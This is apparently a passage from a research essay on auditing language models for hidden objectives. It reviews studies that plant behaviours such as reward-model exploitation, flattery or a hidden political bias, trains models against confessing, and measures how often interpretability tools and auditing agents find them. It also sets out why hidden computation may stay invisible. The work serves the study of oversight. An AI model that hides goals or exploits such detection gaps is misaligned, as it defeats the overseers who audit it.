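Researchers can measure whether such leads help by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. So the exercise doesn't show that auditors can find a hidden objective from a model's internal features alone.

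Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test of the idea, using 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Among them, the models had 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
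|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Imitated user messages, also with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the answers, also with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Models steered along an honesty direction often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. This is striking because an honesty direction is the kind of shared feature an auditor would hope to reuse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but sometimes helped a lot. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs by showing features related to AI governance, though three other tools did better on that model.

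Tools that read activity helped most when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had been trained only lightly against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, they made the auditing agent slightly worse on average. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the value of such tools depends on what is hidden. All three of its tools helped auditors discover a planted racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find.

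The agents might have been bad at using the tools. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) addressed this possibility with a more controlled test in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on at most four of them. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models' explanations of their rule were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive the output is to each piece of information improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected what was in the prompt, not which parts of it determined the answer.

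Planted behaviours may also be unrepresentative, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined natural ones. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Agents had to predict whether such an edit would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped in earlier auditing exercises did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The agents weren't allowed to intervene on the model, so the result is evidence against the usefulness of reading the model's internal activity, but it doesn't show how useful patching would be.

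In most of these exercises, auditors ran the tools on the model under audit or a close relative, so they had little or nothing to transfer from a different model family. An auditor might therefore gain little from shared codes, even if every step of the argument up to reading the features were true.

### What is easy to see and what the model uses

Part of the explanation may be that the most visible features are not the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one about 5%. Principal component analysis would show clear clusters for the easy property and almost nothing for the hard one.

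Comparisons between networks have the same bias. The network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. An unfamiliar model could therefore look very similar to a trusted one and still perform extra computation.

The bias also favours features that are common in the training data or that the network learned early. Last digits are simple and extremely common. A loyalty that affects only conversations about foreign policy is neither simple nor common, so I expect it to be much harder to see.

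Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so the computation is correct although the data look like noise. Nobody has shown that a language model does anything like this, but because such encryption exists, there is no general guarantee that what a system computes will be visible in its activity.

A feature that is easy to read from a model's activity may still be hard to use to steer the model. Suppose one coordinate of the activity contains a concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. But the model uses only the first coordinate for the concept, so pushing along the probe's direction also disturbs the second unnecessarily. Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of gap between reading and steering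 in all three of their models. At equal side effects on unrelated text, steering with the best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average activity for true and false answers.

### Number codes as a calibration test

A more modest use for number codes is to test auditing tools. In most audits, when a tool finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the tool missed it. With numbers, the auditor knows the right answers. If a model adds well but a tool can't find the numbers anywhere in its activity, the tool probably missed them.

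Štefánik and colleagues used a probe built from sine waves to recover information that TunedLens, a general tool for translating activity into predicted tokens, missed. When a long number takes up several tokens, Llama's activity at the last one also contains the earlier parts. The probe recovered the part just before the last 99% of the time, while TunedLens managed about 50% at best and recovered nothing from more than two tokens back. An auditor with only TunedLens would have concluded that the model had mostly discarded the earlier parts. Its designers built TunedLens to anticipate the model's output, not to recover earlier input, but auditors will often use tools for purposes like this.

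I would use number codes to reject auditing tools but never to certify them, because people could read too much into a pass. Numbers are about the easiest subject for a tool, since they are common, orderly and come with free labels. The sine-wave probe succeeds because its designers already knew what form the code took, and nobody knows what form a hidden goal takes. A tool that reads last digits perfectly might still miss anything that takes up 5% of the variation.

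A tool that passes should then face a more realistic test. The auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model to follow a secret rule, as Zhong and colleagues did, and see whether the tool finds it. Even this is probably too easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and unusually readable part of a model. Auditors would have much more reason to trust a tool that also helped to predict the model's natural behaviour, but none of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did so.
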